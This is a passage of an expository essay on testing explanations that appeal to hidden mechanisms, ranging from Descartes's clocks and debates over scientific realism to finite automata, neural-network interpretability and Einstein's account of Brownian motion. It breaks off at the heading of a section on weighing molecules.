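# Testing explanations that appeal to hidden mechanisms, from atoms to neural networks

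## The black-box argument and what it claims

A black box is a system that people study through its inputs and outputs. A psychologist may study an animal's brain this way, an engineer may study a sealed component, and a customer may study a computer program whose owner keeps the code private. Explanations of such systems usually describe an internal mechanism, meaning parts whose activities and organisation together produce the behaviour. A watch keeps time because a spring drives a train of wheels, and a gas presses on its container because molecules strike the walls. People can open the watch to check its mechanism but can't check the gas that way, and philosophers and scientists have disagreed for nearly four centuries about how much this matters.

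Their disagreement is part of the debate over scientific realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, realists believe what the best theories claim about both observable and unobservable things. "Observable" here means perceptible by the unaided human senses, so planets and platypuses are observable but proteins and protons are not, even if instruments can detect them. Some antirealists treat talk of unobservable things as only a tool for prediction. Others take it literally but withhold belief.

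### The argument in steps

The phrase "black-box argument" has no standard source. One can reconstruct the argument in five steps, most of which somebody has defended in print.

1. A hypothesis about the inside of a system has consequences for its outside, and observers can check those consequences. René Descartes described his own physics in these terms.
2. Different insides can have the same consequences outside, so a hypothesis that passes the check may still be false. Descartes conceded this, and Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld pressed it.
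3. When the parts are large, somebody can open the system and see which hypothesis is right.
4. When the parts are too small to see, nobody can do this. The philosopher Wesley Salmon set this step beside the previous one.
5. Hypotheses about very small parts therefore lack a check that hypotheses about large parts have.

Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, comes closest to a single statement of the argument. He wrote that we can regard the things in the world as black boxes whose inner workings we want to expose. We can observe the workings of a clock directly, but not those of a container of gas, because molecules are too small to see with the naked eye, a magnifying glass or a simple optical microscope. Salmon, a realist, raised this difficulty in order to answer it.

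Step 5 can be read modestly, as saying that one check is missing, or strongly, as saying that nobody can test hypotheses about tiny parts at all, so nobody should believe them. The first four steps support only the modest reading, and step 1 contradicts the strong one, since checking consequences is a test. The strong reading needs a further premise, that no number of successful checks on the outside ever gives good reason for a belief about the inside, and most of the dispute is about that premise.

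Some people who accept the black-box argument prefer to do without mechanisms. In *Phenomenological Theories*, Bunge described a common comparison of theories to boxes. Dials on the outside stand for observable properties, and pieces inside stand for hypothetical quantities such as atomic weight. He noted that admirers of thermodynamics have praised it for keeping to observable properties and leaving out entities they considered dubious, such as atoms.

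### Two clocks, a cipher and a closed watch

In *Principles of Philosophy* (1644), Descartes held that natural effects almost always depend on structures too small for the senses. A tree, for example, grows over a day by gaining bodies that nobody has ever perceived. He anticipated the objection that he wrote about particles as though he had seen them. He answered that he had worked out what sizes, shapes and positions tiny bodies could have and what visible effects would follow, and had then found those effects in nature. He compared this to the way people who know machinery look at some parts of a machine and guess the design of the rest. He thought machines differ from natural bodies only in that their working parts are mostly big enough to see, because people have to be able to make them.

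Descartes conceded that God could have produced everything we see in many different ways, just as a craftsman can make two equally reliable clocks that look alike from outside but have quite different mechanisms inside. He said he would be content if his account fitted all the phenomena, since medicine and mechanics need no more than that.

Descartes took back much of this in the next article. Suppose someone has a message in code, guesses that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, and finds that the whole text turns into sensible Latin. Another code and another meaning remain possible, but nobody would believe in them, especially if the message is long. Descartes called this moral certainty, or certainty sufficient for everyday purposes. He claimed at least as much certainty for his physics, in which he derived magnetism, fire and the structure of the world from a few principles.

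The strength of this reply depends on how little freedom the decipherer has. An alphabet of 26 letters allows only 25 shifts of the kind Descartes described, and a wrong shift will hardly ever turn a long page into good Latin. But a decipherer who may pick a new substitution for every character can make the page yield any text of the same length, so the fact that the result makes sense is no evidence that the reading is correct. We therefore have to weigh the number of phenomena a hypothesis fits against the number of things its author could adjust. Descartes himself used few principles but had a great many particle shapes to choose from. He explained magnets by "striated" particles that stream through suitably shaped passages in iron, and physicists gave up both the particles and the passages long ago.

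Laudan (1981), in *The clock metaphor and hypotheses*, credits Descartes with whatever promise British thinkers saw in the method of hypothesis between 1650 and 1670. The chemist Robert Boyle was among those who took up the clock metaphor. According to Schoen (2002), in *Clocks, God, and Scientific Realism*, Boyle thought that a hypothesis becomes more likely to be true as it fits more phenomena of more varied kinds. But the great clock at Strasbourg struck the hours, plotted the planets, showed eclipses and moved a mechanical cockerel, and a clockmaker able to design it could have produced all these effects with a different mechanism. Fitting varied effects was therefore not enough to identify the actual mechanism. On Schoen's account, Boyle addressed this problem with theology, arguing that a wise creator would use the fewest and simplest means. Anyone who prefers the simplest mechanism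 today without the theology needs another reason to expect nature to be simple.

Einstein and Infeld restated the problem in 1938. In *The Evolution of Physics* they compared the physicist to a man with a closed watch, who sees the hands move and hears the ticking but cannot open the case. He may picture a mechanism that would account for everything he observes, but he can never be quite sure that no other mechanism would. Einstein and Infeld added that he cannot even imagine what it would mean to compare his picture with the real mechanism. A watchmaker can make that comparison for an actual watch, but their point was about physical concepts in general, which they called free creations of the mind. They held that experiment tests a whole system of guesses at once, never one guess alone. Just before the watch passage, they had applied this to the motion of the planets, where another system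 built on different assumptions might work as well. Since planets are large and visible, step 2 of the argument does not depend on size.

In step 2, the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations, which philosophers call underdetermination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* gives an example from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. Suppose a surveyor uses light rays to measure the angles of the triangle formed by three mountaintops and gets a total of 180 degrees. He could conclude that space is Euclidean and light travels in straight lines, or that space is curved, the true total is greater than 180 degrees, and some force bends the light just enough to hide the difference. Both explanations fit the measurement. Poincaré held that no fact decides between them and that physicists choose one by convention, for simplicity.

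Two rival mechanisms can agree on all the evidence collected so far but differ on an experiment that somebody could do tomorrow, or they can agree on every possible experiment of a certain type. A mechanism is identifiable from a given kind of evidence if that evidence singles it out within a stated class. For some classes, such as the abstract machines called finite automata, mathematicians have proved when this holds.

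### What realists and their critics answer

Realists hold that the inference is the same whatever the size of the hidden thing. If scratching in the wall and missing cheese justify belief in a mouse that nobody has seen, then symptoms that pass from person to person can justify belief in a virus. Devitt (2020), in *An Ignored Argument for Scientific Realism*, calls this the basic argument. If we suppose that certain unobservable things exist, we can explain the behaviour of observed things, which would otherwise be inexplicable. He distinguishes this from the better-known no-miracles argument, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true.

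Critics say the no-miracles argument ignores base rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a medical test that never misses a disease but wrongly flags one healthy person in ten. If one person in a thousand has the disease, the test flags that person and about a hundred healthy ones, so someone who tests positive has roughly a one per cent chance of being ill. A theory's success may likewise be a poor sign of truth if true theories are rare among those that people could have proposed, and nobody knows how rare they are. Devitt also finds the no-miracles argument dubious, but this objection does not persuade him. In his view, any general case for realism gets its force from particular explanations of particular phenomena, so one has to examine those explanations case by case.

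Devitt also answers one sort of rival. For any theory T, there is another on which the world merely behaves as if T were true. Both yield the same predictions, but the "as if" theory explains none of them. That seems right, and it rules out the "as if" theory, but it doesn't rule out Descartes's second clock, whose wheels explain the movement of the hands as well as the first clock's do. Devitt requires that an acceptable explanation be good in itself, plausible given what else we know, and better than any actual or likely alternative. The realist's reply is therefore only as strong as the work investigators have done to exclude other mechanisms.

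Scientists have sometimes accepted a hidden mechanism too early. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston and heat by a fluid called caloric, and neither exists. Physicists also once had good reason to doubt atoms. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they had no consistent model of the atom by the 1880s, because the light that gases emit seemed to require atoms that vibrate, while measurements of heat capacity seemed to require rigid ones. Most physicists accepted atoms only after Jean Perrin's experiments in the early twentieth century.

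Grover Maxwell gave a different reply in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), challenging the boundary between steps 3 and 4. He imagined a scientist named Jones who, before microscopes existed, supposed that "crobes" spread disease. These were creatures like lice but too small to see. Philosophers of his day called them unobservable in principle and treated them as useful fictions, until someone invented the microscope. Maxwell then described a series that runs from looking through a vacuum to looking through a window-pane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one. He argued that looking doesn't turn into inferring at any point in the series, since otherwise we might have to say that people who wear glasses only infer what is in front of them. Molecules also form a series, from hydrogen through proteins and viruses up to a diamond, which is a single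 molecule that anyone can hold. Maxwell thought it absurd to say that the things in this series exist to different degrees.

Maxwell's series does not prove that its two ends are alike. Noon differs from midnight even though dusk has no sharp beginning. An antirealist can therefore accept every step in the series and still distrust claims about electrons. I think Maxwell's stronger argument against antirealism does not need the series.

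What people can observe depends on their instruments and their physiology, and both can change. Grover Maxwell imagined a mutant who sees X-rays as others see light. He also imagined newly discovered particles that would let people with an altered sense perceive electrons. He thought the electron case extremely improbable, but it involves no contradiction, so what people can observe today is a poor guide to what exists.

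Bas van Fraassen accepts that theories about unobservable things are meaningful and may be true, but denies that using them commits anyone to believing them. In his view, which he named constructive empiricism in 1980, accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it gets the observable phenomena right. The chapter *Constructive empiricism* illustrates this with the rainbow. Optical theory leads us to expect a coloured arc at 40 to 42 degrees around the direction of sunlight, and we see one there.

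Van Fraassen's position gives step 5 a precise meaning when applied to black boxes. The wheels of a watch are observable even while the case is shut, because someone could open it and see them. A theory that gets every observable fact about the watch right must therefore get the wheels right, whereas a theory of a gas can get every observable fact right and still be wrong about molecules. His position now depends heavily on the line between observable and unobservable, and the chapter *Why not Big E* counts the arbitrariness of that line as an enduring difficulty for him. He can reply that a distinction can be vague and still be real. It is harder to explain why what we should believe depends on what the human eye can see.

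### Three reasons why a mechanism goes unseen

The famous examples mix up different obstacles to observation. Descartes's clocks and Einstein and Infeld's watch have parts of ordinary size inside a closed case. The observer lacks access, which a tool or the owner's permission would supply. The molecules of a gas are too small to see even when the container is open. Better instruments may remove that obstacle, as they did for Jones.

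Sometimes every part is visible, and the explanation refers to something other than the parts. In Descartes's example of a coded letter, the reader can see every character but has to find the key to learn what the characters mean. Neither better access to the characters nor magnification would help him. The black-box argument, as stated in the five steps, concerns only small parts, so its conclusion does not extend to closed cases or coded letters without further reasons.

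### Predicting, intervening and inspecting

Jones's story also contains three different tests. One is predicting outputs, which he did by deriving consequences from his theory and checking them. This test is strongest when the predictions concern cases that were not used to build the hypothesis. It cannot rule out rival theories that have the same consequences.

Jones also had people heat or chemically treat the things that patients had touched, and within ten years the death rate fell by 40 per cent. This was an intervention, a deliberate change to a part to see what else changes. One can intervene on a part without seeing it. In a commentary on Salmon's 1984 book *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World*, published under the same title, Campaner (2012) observes that philosophers now give interventions a large role in finding out what a mechanism consists of. But the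 fall in deaths directly shows only that treating objects prevents disease. The hypothesis still has to include the claim that the treatment works by killing crobes. Schoen makes a similar point with a crank on the outside of a clock, which might wind a spring, spool a rope or connect to nothing.

An investigator who can access a system's internal parts can test an explanation better by removing or silencing them one at a time, which researchers call ablation. But ablation can mislead when parts are redundant. If two complete mechanisms both drive a clock's hands, the hands keep moving when either is removed, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the removed mechanism did nothing.

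Finally, inspection means examining the parts themselves, as Jones did once he had a microscope. It can rule out a rival explanation that no prediction would have ruled out, for example by showing that a clock thought to run on a spring has no spring in it. But inspection does not show what each part contributes. Someone who sees forty wheels at rest still has to turn one and watch to learn which of them drive the hands.

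### Neural networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by a long series of simple sums. Its basic element is a unit. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple rule. A common rule replaces negative totals with zero. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b computes

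a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

The result, a, is the unit's activation. Activations change with each input, while weights stay the same. Engineers arrange units in layers, with each layer's activations serving as the next layer's inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden, though anyone with the program can print every number in them.

Two tiny networks show how this works. Each should compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs x₁ and x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise. Network A has hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂. Network B has hidden units h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and its output is h₁ + h₂.

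| Inputs | A: h₁, h₂ | A: output | B: h₁, h₂ | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Like Descartes's clocks, networks A and B look the same from outside but work differently inside. Network A adds up the inputs and applies a correction when both are 1, while network B measures how far each input exceeds the other. Their outputs match on the four inputs in the table, but on the input ½, ½ network A gives 1 and network B gives 0. An ablation would also distinguish them, since setting h₂ to zero makes A wrong only on the input 1, 1 and B wrong only on 0, 1. Reading the weights would show the difference directly. Swapping the two hidden units of B, each with its own weights, would change only their names, and two networks that differ only in this way are equivalent up to relabelling.

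Engineers specify the network's layers, a large set of examples and the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A training program then finds the weights. It starts from random weights and calculates for each one whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Two runs from different random starts can end with different weights and nearly the same behaviour.

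A large language model is a network of this general kind with billions of weights or more. A program cuts text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. The network uses these lists to compute a probability for every possible next token. People outside the company that owns a model may have no access to its weights. People who have the weights can read all of them, but they face the problem of the coded letter. The explanations they want refer to features, which are properties of the text that the network represents, and the file has no labels showing where the features are.

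## Finite automata: what inputs and outputs can reveal

A finite automaton is an idealised machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each input moves it to a next state, and each state produces an output. Lifts and vending machines work in roughly this way. Mathematicians can list every automaton of a given size, so they can prove what an experimenter can and cannot learn about an automaton's internal workings from its inputs and outputs.

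Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, define a finite automaton by a finite set of states and two functions. The transition table Δ gives the next state Δ(s, σ) for each state s and input σ. The output function F gives the machine's output F(s) in each state s. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs but not the states.

### Three lamps with one button

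Suppose a lamp is off, and each press of its only button switches it on or off. Here are three designs that would do this.

| Lamp | States | Light | Effect of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | P, Q | off in P, on in Q | P → Q → P |
| Four-state | A, B, C, D | off in A and C, on in B and D | A → B → C → D → A |
| Counter | 0, 1, 2, … 1,000 | off at even numbers, on at odd | adds 1, but has no effect at 1,000 |

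No sequence of presses can distinguish the two-state lamp from the four-state lamp. States A and C both show a dark lamp and respond identically to all later presses, so one of them is redundant. But the two lamps differ inside. Someone who opened the case could count the positions of the switch, or jam the step from C to D and find that the first press still works and the third doesn't. Swapping the names P and Q would only relabel the states of the two-state lamp, without changing anything inside it.

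The counter lamp behaves like the other two for 1,000 presses. At press 1,001 it stays dark while they light up. An experiment with at least 1,001 presses therefore distinguishes it from both, but an experimenter who stops at 1,000 sees no sign that the lamps will differ.

### What Moore proved

Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, showed that the experimenter's problem with the counter lamp arises with every machine. For any finite experiment on a machine, even one that uses several identical copies, some other machine would have produced the same record, although a further experiment would tell the two apart. One can build this other machine by adding a counter to the original and making it behave differently once the count exceeds the length of the experiment. The same construction works for a longer experiment, with a larger counter.

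If the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states, then after enough presses they can deduce that the lamp will keep alternating, rather than just guess. Suppose the lamp has at most 1,000 states and alternates for 1,000 presses. Counting the start, it has passed through 1,001 moments, so it must have been in the same state at two of them. It showed the same light both times, so the number of presses between them was even. From the same state, the same presses always have the same effects, so the lamp must repeat that stretch and alternate for ever. The counter lamp is ruled out because it needs 1,001 states.

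Moore proved a general result of this kind under three conditions:

- The experimenter knows how many states the machine has. An upper limit would also do, since the list of candidates would still be finite.
- The machine is strongly connected, meaning that some sequence of inputs leads from any state to any other.
- No two states are redundant, so for any two states some sequence of inputs produces different outputs.

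A single experiment then identifies the machine, up to relabelling, by elimination. The experimenter lists every candidate machine in every possible starting state, then repeatedly picks two candidates that differ by more than labels and applies inputs for which they would produce different outputs. Each round rules out at least one candidate, and the list is finite, so the process ends.

The lamps show what the second and third conditions are for. The four-state lamp violates the third. The counter lamp violates the second, because it can never leave its last state. Someone who first tries it after its thousandth press will never see it light, and can't discover that it once did.

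For a machine with n states, m possible inputs and p possible outputs, Moore's bound on the length of the experiment is

n^(nm+2) · pⁿ / n!

Most of this formula counts candidate machines. The transition table has nm cells, each of which can hold any of n states, and each state can have any of p outputs, so there are n^(nm) · pⁿ possible tables. Each machine appears as n! of these tables, one for each way of naming its states, so dividing by n! gives the number of distinct machines. The bound allows n² inputs for each machine. For ten states, two input symbols and two output symbols, the bound is about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ inputs.

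That is an upper bound, and many machines can be identified much sooner, but some that are identifiable in the mathematical sense would take too long to identify by experiment. One example is a lock with two buttons and a light that comes on only after a secret sequence of 40 presses, where any wrong press returns the lock to the beginning. It has 41 states and meets all of Moore's conditions. There are 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion, and each press can complete at most one of them. In the worst case, an experimenter who presses once a second needs about 35,000 years.

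Calude and colleagues merge all states of a machine that respond alike to every sequence of inputs, and prove that the result has the fewest states of any machine with that behaviour. Any other machine of the same size and behaviour is identical to it except for how its states are labelled. The construction uses only responses, so someone who knew all of them could find this smallest machine. But it may not be the machine in the case. For example, the construction reduces the four-state lamp to the two-state lamp.

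Moore also found a limit that remains even when the experimenter has the whole transition table and only wants to know which state the machine started in. His example has four states:

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For any two of these states, some experiment can tell them apart. For instance, input 0 separates 1 from 2, and input 1 separates 1 from 3. But input 0 also sends both 1 and 3 to state 4, after which no experiment can distinguish them, and input 1 likewise sends 1 and 2 to a single state. So if the machine started in state 1, either first input destroys some of the evidence needed to establish that. Two copies in the same starting state would solve the problem, because the experimenter could give each a different input. Physicists have compared this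 with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more accurate measurement of a particle's position goes with a less accurate one of its momentum. But the automaton is not a quantum system, and anyone who opened it could read its state.

### Ashby's sealed box

Ashby (1956), who came to the subject from psychiatry, took the term "black box" from electrical engineering in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He mentions a secret, sealed bomb-sight that had become defective. Someone had to decide, without opening it, whether it was worth sending back for repair. He saw the same problem when a psychologist studies a rat in a maze and when a clinician studies a patient with brain damage, though the damage also provides evidence about the brain's parts.

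In Ashby's scheme the experimenter writes down the input and output at each moment, in a list that he calls the protocol. He then looks for regularities. In one of Ashby's examples, a box with two inputs, α and β, shows one of four outputs, f, g, h or j. Seventeen observations yield this table of what follows what:

| Input | after f | after g | after h | after j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
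| β | h | not observed | h | f |

Each combination always had the same successor, so the experimenter can treat the box as a determinate machine. The gap under g can't be filled, because g appeared only at the start and no input brings it back. Ashby's most dramatic example of such an irreversible change is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during the investigation.

If the same combination had different successors, the experimenter would look for another variable, as a chemist does before finding that a reaction depends on traces of chloride. The counter lamp would prompt such a search, because a press turns the dark lamp on 500 times and then fails to.

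Ashby concluded that everything one can learn from a black box comes from recoding the protocol, "all that, and nothing more". This holds for a given choice of inputs and outputs, and a different choice can reveal more. An experimenter who could also hear the four-state lamp's switch might notice a different click in C than in A. *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) applies this point to two machines discussed by the computer scientist Robin Milner. His experimenter can't tell them apart because they are designed to output only yes or no, depending on whether a sequence of inputs belongs to a certain set.

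What recoding can deliver, according to Ashby, is the mechanism "up to an isomorphism". Two machines are isomorphic if one can pair off their states, inputs and outputs so that one transition table turns into the other. This is relabelling of the tables, and the machines themselves may have very little in common. In one of Ashby's examples, a shaft turns a heavy wheel through a spring while the wheel drags through a trough of liquid. In the other, a voltage drives current through a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. Both obey an equation of the form

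a · d²z/dt² + b · dz/dt + c · z = w,

where w is the input and z the output. For the wheel, a, b and c stand for its inertia, the friction and the stiffness of the spring. For the circuit, they depend on the coil, the resistor and the capacitor. If someone matches the values and covers the middle of both devices, no test at the ends will ever show which is which.

Even the question of which variables act on which can lack a unique answer. Ashby gives a system of two variables, where a prime marks the value at the next step:

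x′ = ½(x² + y²) + xy + y
y′ = ½(x² + y²) + xy + x

Suppose a device obeys x′ = y + (x + y)²/2 and y′ = x + (x + y)²/2, so that each variable affects the other. Let u = x − y and v = x + y. Subtracting and adding the two equations gives u′ = −u and v′ = v + v², so neither u nor v affects the other. One investigator could therefore describe the device as two coupled parts and another as two separate ones, and both would predict the same behaviour. To choose between the descriptions, they would have to know which quantities correspond to separate pieces of the device.

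Ashby went on to argue that all real objects are black boxes. We think we see how a bicycle works, but we can't see the forces that hold the atoms of its metal together, and a child can ride it knowing only that pushing the pedals turns the wheels. He has a point about the atoms. But a child who has looked at the chain also knows what will happen if it comes off, which the record of pedals and wheels doesn't show. Even if opening a box always reveals smaller closed boxes, it may still rule out many mistaken ideas about the larger one.

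### Theories with and without an inside

Bunge's essay on phenomenological theories, which compares theories to boxes with dials, distinguishes black-box theories from "translucent-box" theories, a distinction that fits the lamps well. A black-box theory treats the system as a unit and connects its inputs with its outputs. It may use intermediate variables to do this, but they aren't meant to represent anything inside the system. A translucent-box theory describes the inside and derives the behaviour from it. For a gas, thermodynamics is a black-box theory, and the theory of moving molecules is a translucent-box theory.

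For the lamp, "it is on after an odd number of presses" is a black-box theory. "Each press turns a ratchet by one tooth, and every second tooth closes a contact" is a translucent-box theory. The two-state automaton is in between because it has internal states but doesn't specify what realises them. A ratchet, a relay or a pair of transistors could do so, and Moore's experiment would identify all of these as the same machine. Moore's theorem therefore lets us recover how the states are organised but not what the parts are, which is less than we usually expect from an explanation by mechanism.

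Bunge thought the extra risk in describing the inside was a merit, since a theory with more claims can be wrong in more ways. Unlike the rule about odd numbers, the ratchet theory implies that there is a ratchet in the case and that the lamp will stop working if the teeth wear down. But testing these implications requires more than the button and the light, so an experimenter limited to those gains nothing from the extra risk.

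### Block's table of conversations

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to judge whether a machine is intelligent by its typed conversation. The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 with an imaginary machine. A person can type only so much in an hour, so a one-hour test has a finite number of possible conversations. Programmers would list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types something, the machine would find a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and copy out the next line.

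This machine would pass the test without working anything out, and Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block used it to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. In his view, two systems could share all their actual and possible behaviour and still differ in whether that behaviour is intelligent. Elsewhere, Block pointed out that ordinary descriptions of behaviour already assume something about its causes. For example, the same motions might be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on what caused them.

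*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his philosophical conclusion, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the nature of its internal processes. This dispute matters little for the question of mechanism. Whatever we call intelligent, a machine that looks up its answers works differently from one that composes them, and an hour's transcript would fit both.

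Block's machine resembles the counter lamp. Its table holds answers for an hour of conversation, so a judge who kept going might expose it in the sixty-first minute. But a larger table could cover a longer conversation, whatever its length. If nothing limits the table's size, behaviour over a finite time can never rule one out.

### What a limit on size excludes

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. If the judge types only 200 words, with only ten plausible choices for each, the table needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A time limit also rules out the table, because a machine that answers within a minute couldn't be using one that large. Even if each entry took up a single atom, packed as tightly as in a solid, light would take about 10⁴⁸ seconds to cross the table, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

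Block answered that his argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle. That is a fair answer for a claim about what the word "intelligent" means. But an investigator studying an actual machine wants to know how it produces its answers, and can use what is known about the size and speed limits of real machines. For this purpose, the reply to Block succeeds. If a system of ordinary size sensibly answers far more questions than it could store answers for, it must produce many of those answers by some process that reuses the same parts.

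This doesn't show which process is at work, and it doesn't rule out Moore's impostor. A table grows with the number of possible histories. With two buttons, each further press doubles that number, so a table for 1,000 presses is as infeasible as Block's. A counter only has to keep track of the number of presses. Ten two-position switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint positions, which is enough for the counter lamp, and forty switches could delay the failure for a trillion presses.

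A limit on the number of parts is therefore very different from a limit on the number of states. A small case is good evidence against a giant table, but almost no evidence against a small device that will behave differently after testing ends. To rule out such a device by pressing the button, the experimenter needs a limit on the number of states, which can't be inferred from the record of presses and lights. That limit has to come from knowledge of how the system is built, as when researchers recover a neural network's weights from its answers after assuming how its layers are arranged. For the lamp, it would be enough if the maker assured the experimenter that the case holds only nine two-position switches. Nine switches have 512 joint positions, so the experimenter could stop after 512 alternating presses.

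## Atoms: testing a mechanism that could not be seen

Moore's experimenter works through a finite list of candidate machines. Physicists around 1900 had one well-developed candidate for what makes up a glass of water, and no such list of alternatives. The candidate was that water consists of a vast number of molecules in constant random motion, each made of atoms. Nobody had ever seen a molecule, yet most of the doubters came to accept that they exist within about fifteen years, largely because of how visible grains of resin move in water.

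### Reasons for doubt

John Dalton claimed in 1808 that every chemical element has its own kind of particle. According to Bigg's *Evident atoms* (2008), chemists spent the rest of the century arguing over whether atoms were real or only working tools. They could calculate with the fixed proportions in which substances combine whether or not atoms existed.

The kinetic theory derives the pressure and viscosity of a gas from the motion of its molecules. But it seemed to conflict with the second law of thermodynamics, which says that heat cannot pass by itself from a cold body to a hot one. The laws of motion for colliding molecules work equally well in reverse, so they allow heat to pass in either direction. James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann answered that the second law holds only with overwhelming probability, which many physicists disliked.

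The physicist Ernst Mach objected more generally that science should describe, as economically as possible, how our sensations depend on one another. He regarded atoms as an aid to thought, like a mathematical device, and saw no reason to believe they were real. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, hoped to base the subject on energy instead. In his 1904 textbook, quoted in *On the question of realism* (Maddy, 2020), he called the atomic hypothesis "exceedingly useful" but warned readers not to confuse the picture with reality.

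The French physicist Jean Perrin did more than anyone to change the sceptics' minds about atoms, though he agreed that their doubts had long been legitimate. In the preface to *Atoms*, Perrin (1916) compared the atomist to somebody studying a machine. Until he can take the machine apart, only its visible parts have objective reality for him, but he also tries to guess what hidden gears would explain its motion. Perrin thought that atoms might one day be as easy to observe as microbes.

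In a 1903 book, he had already used microbes to answer the empiricists. Bigg reports that he accepted sensation as the only reality, as long as possible sensations counted as well as actual ones. He argued that biologists could have worked out all of Pasteur's theory of infection without a microscope, and it would still have been possible to see the microbes. Grover Maxwell made much the same point sixty years later with his story of Jones and the crobes.

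### Grains that never settle

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown described how tiny particles in water jitter without stopping. Perrin recounts how later observers ruled out one ordinary cause after another. Currents would carry neighbouring grains along together, but the grains move independently even when less than a diameter apart. The motion is just as lively at night in the country, away from traffic that might shake the microscope. Dimming the light or changing its colour makes no difference, nor does changing the material of the grain. The motion even continues in drops of liquid that have been inside quartz for thousands of years, so its cause can't be anything that fades with time. It does depend on the size of the grain and the viscosity of the liquid. Christian Wiener concluded in 1863 that the cause must lie in the internal movements of the liquid.

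On the molecular theory, molecules strike the grain from all sides, and on so small an object the blows don't quite balance, so it jitters. This also explains why a grain denser than water sometimes rises by itself, turning a little of the water's heat into work, which the second law of thermodynamics seems to forbid. Maxwell and Boltzmann had said that such exceptions must happen on a small scale. A one-kilogram brick should jitter too, but Perrin calculated that it would take so long to jump up one storey that geological epochs would be negligible in comparison.

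Still, Wiener had reached his conclusion by elimination, and he could eliminate only the causes people had thought of. A stricter test would use the molecular theory to predict a number that measurement could show to be wrong.

### Einstein's relation

Albert Einstein made the prediction in 1905. It contains Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in a mole, a standard quantity of any substance. A mole of oxygen weighs 32 grams. The kinetic theory had already yielded an estimate for N of about 62 × 10²², based on the viscosity of gases, with a probable error of some 30 per cent.

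Earlier observers had tried to measure a grain's speed, and their figures implied an energy about 100,000 times too small. A grain changes direction too often for anyone to follow its path, so the measured speed depends on how often the observer looks. Einstein instead used the grain's displacement, the straight line from its starting point to its position after a time t.

In Perrin's outline of the derivation, a grain takes n steps of length ℓ along a line, each equally likely to go left or right, so its average displacement is zero. Squaring the sum of the steps gives ℓ² for each step, plus products of different steps, which are negative as often as positive and cancel out on average. The mean squared displacement ⟨x²⟩ is therefore nℓ². Since the number of steps is proportional to the time t, ⟨x²⟩ is also proportional to t.

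This wandering makes grains spread from crowded places to emptier ones. Consider a tube in which the concentration of grains falls by g per unit of length from left to right, and let every grain move a distance X in time t, half of them each way. Half the grains within X to the left of a given cross-section then cross it to the right, and half of those within X on the other side cross it to the left. The average concentrations of the two stretches differ by gX, so the net number crossing each unit of area is ½gX². The diffusion coefficient D is defined so that this number equals Dgt. Hence

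⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt.

The last part uses gravity to find D. A grain of radius a in a liquid of viscosity η sinks at a speed F/(6πηa), where F is its weight less the buoyancy of the liquid. If the concentration is c, sinking takes cF/(6πηa) grains down through each unit of area per second. When the distribution has become steady, diffusion takes the same number up, so Dg = cF/(6πηa). Einstein also assumed that grains exert a pressure just as gas molecules do, equal to cRT/N, where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. The difference in pressure across a thin layer must support the grains in it, so gRT/N = cF. Dividing one equation by the other removes c, g and F and leaves D = RT/(6πηaN). Therefore

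⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN).

For a grain of radius 0.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) in water at 20 °C, the predicted movement over 30 seconds is large enough to see easily in a microscope. With R = 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, T = 293 kelvins, η = 0.001 pascal-seconds and the modern value N = 6.02 × 10²³, ⟨x²⟩ is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres, and its square root is about 5 micrometres. In two minutes, four times as long, the grain would typically move 10 micrometres. If water were perfectly continuous, N would in effect be infinite and the grain would not wander at all.

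Ordinary laboratory equipment can measure everything in the relation except N, the number of molecules in a mole. An experimenter who measures the displacements can therefore calculate N without seeing any molecules.

### Weighing a molecule with resin

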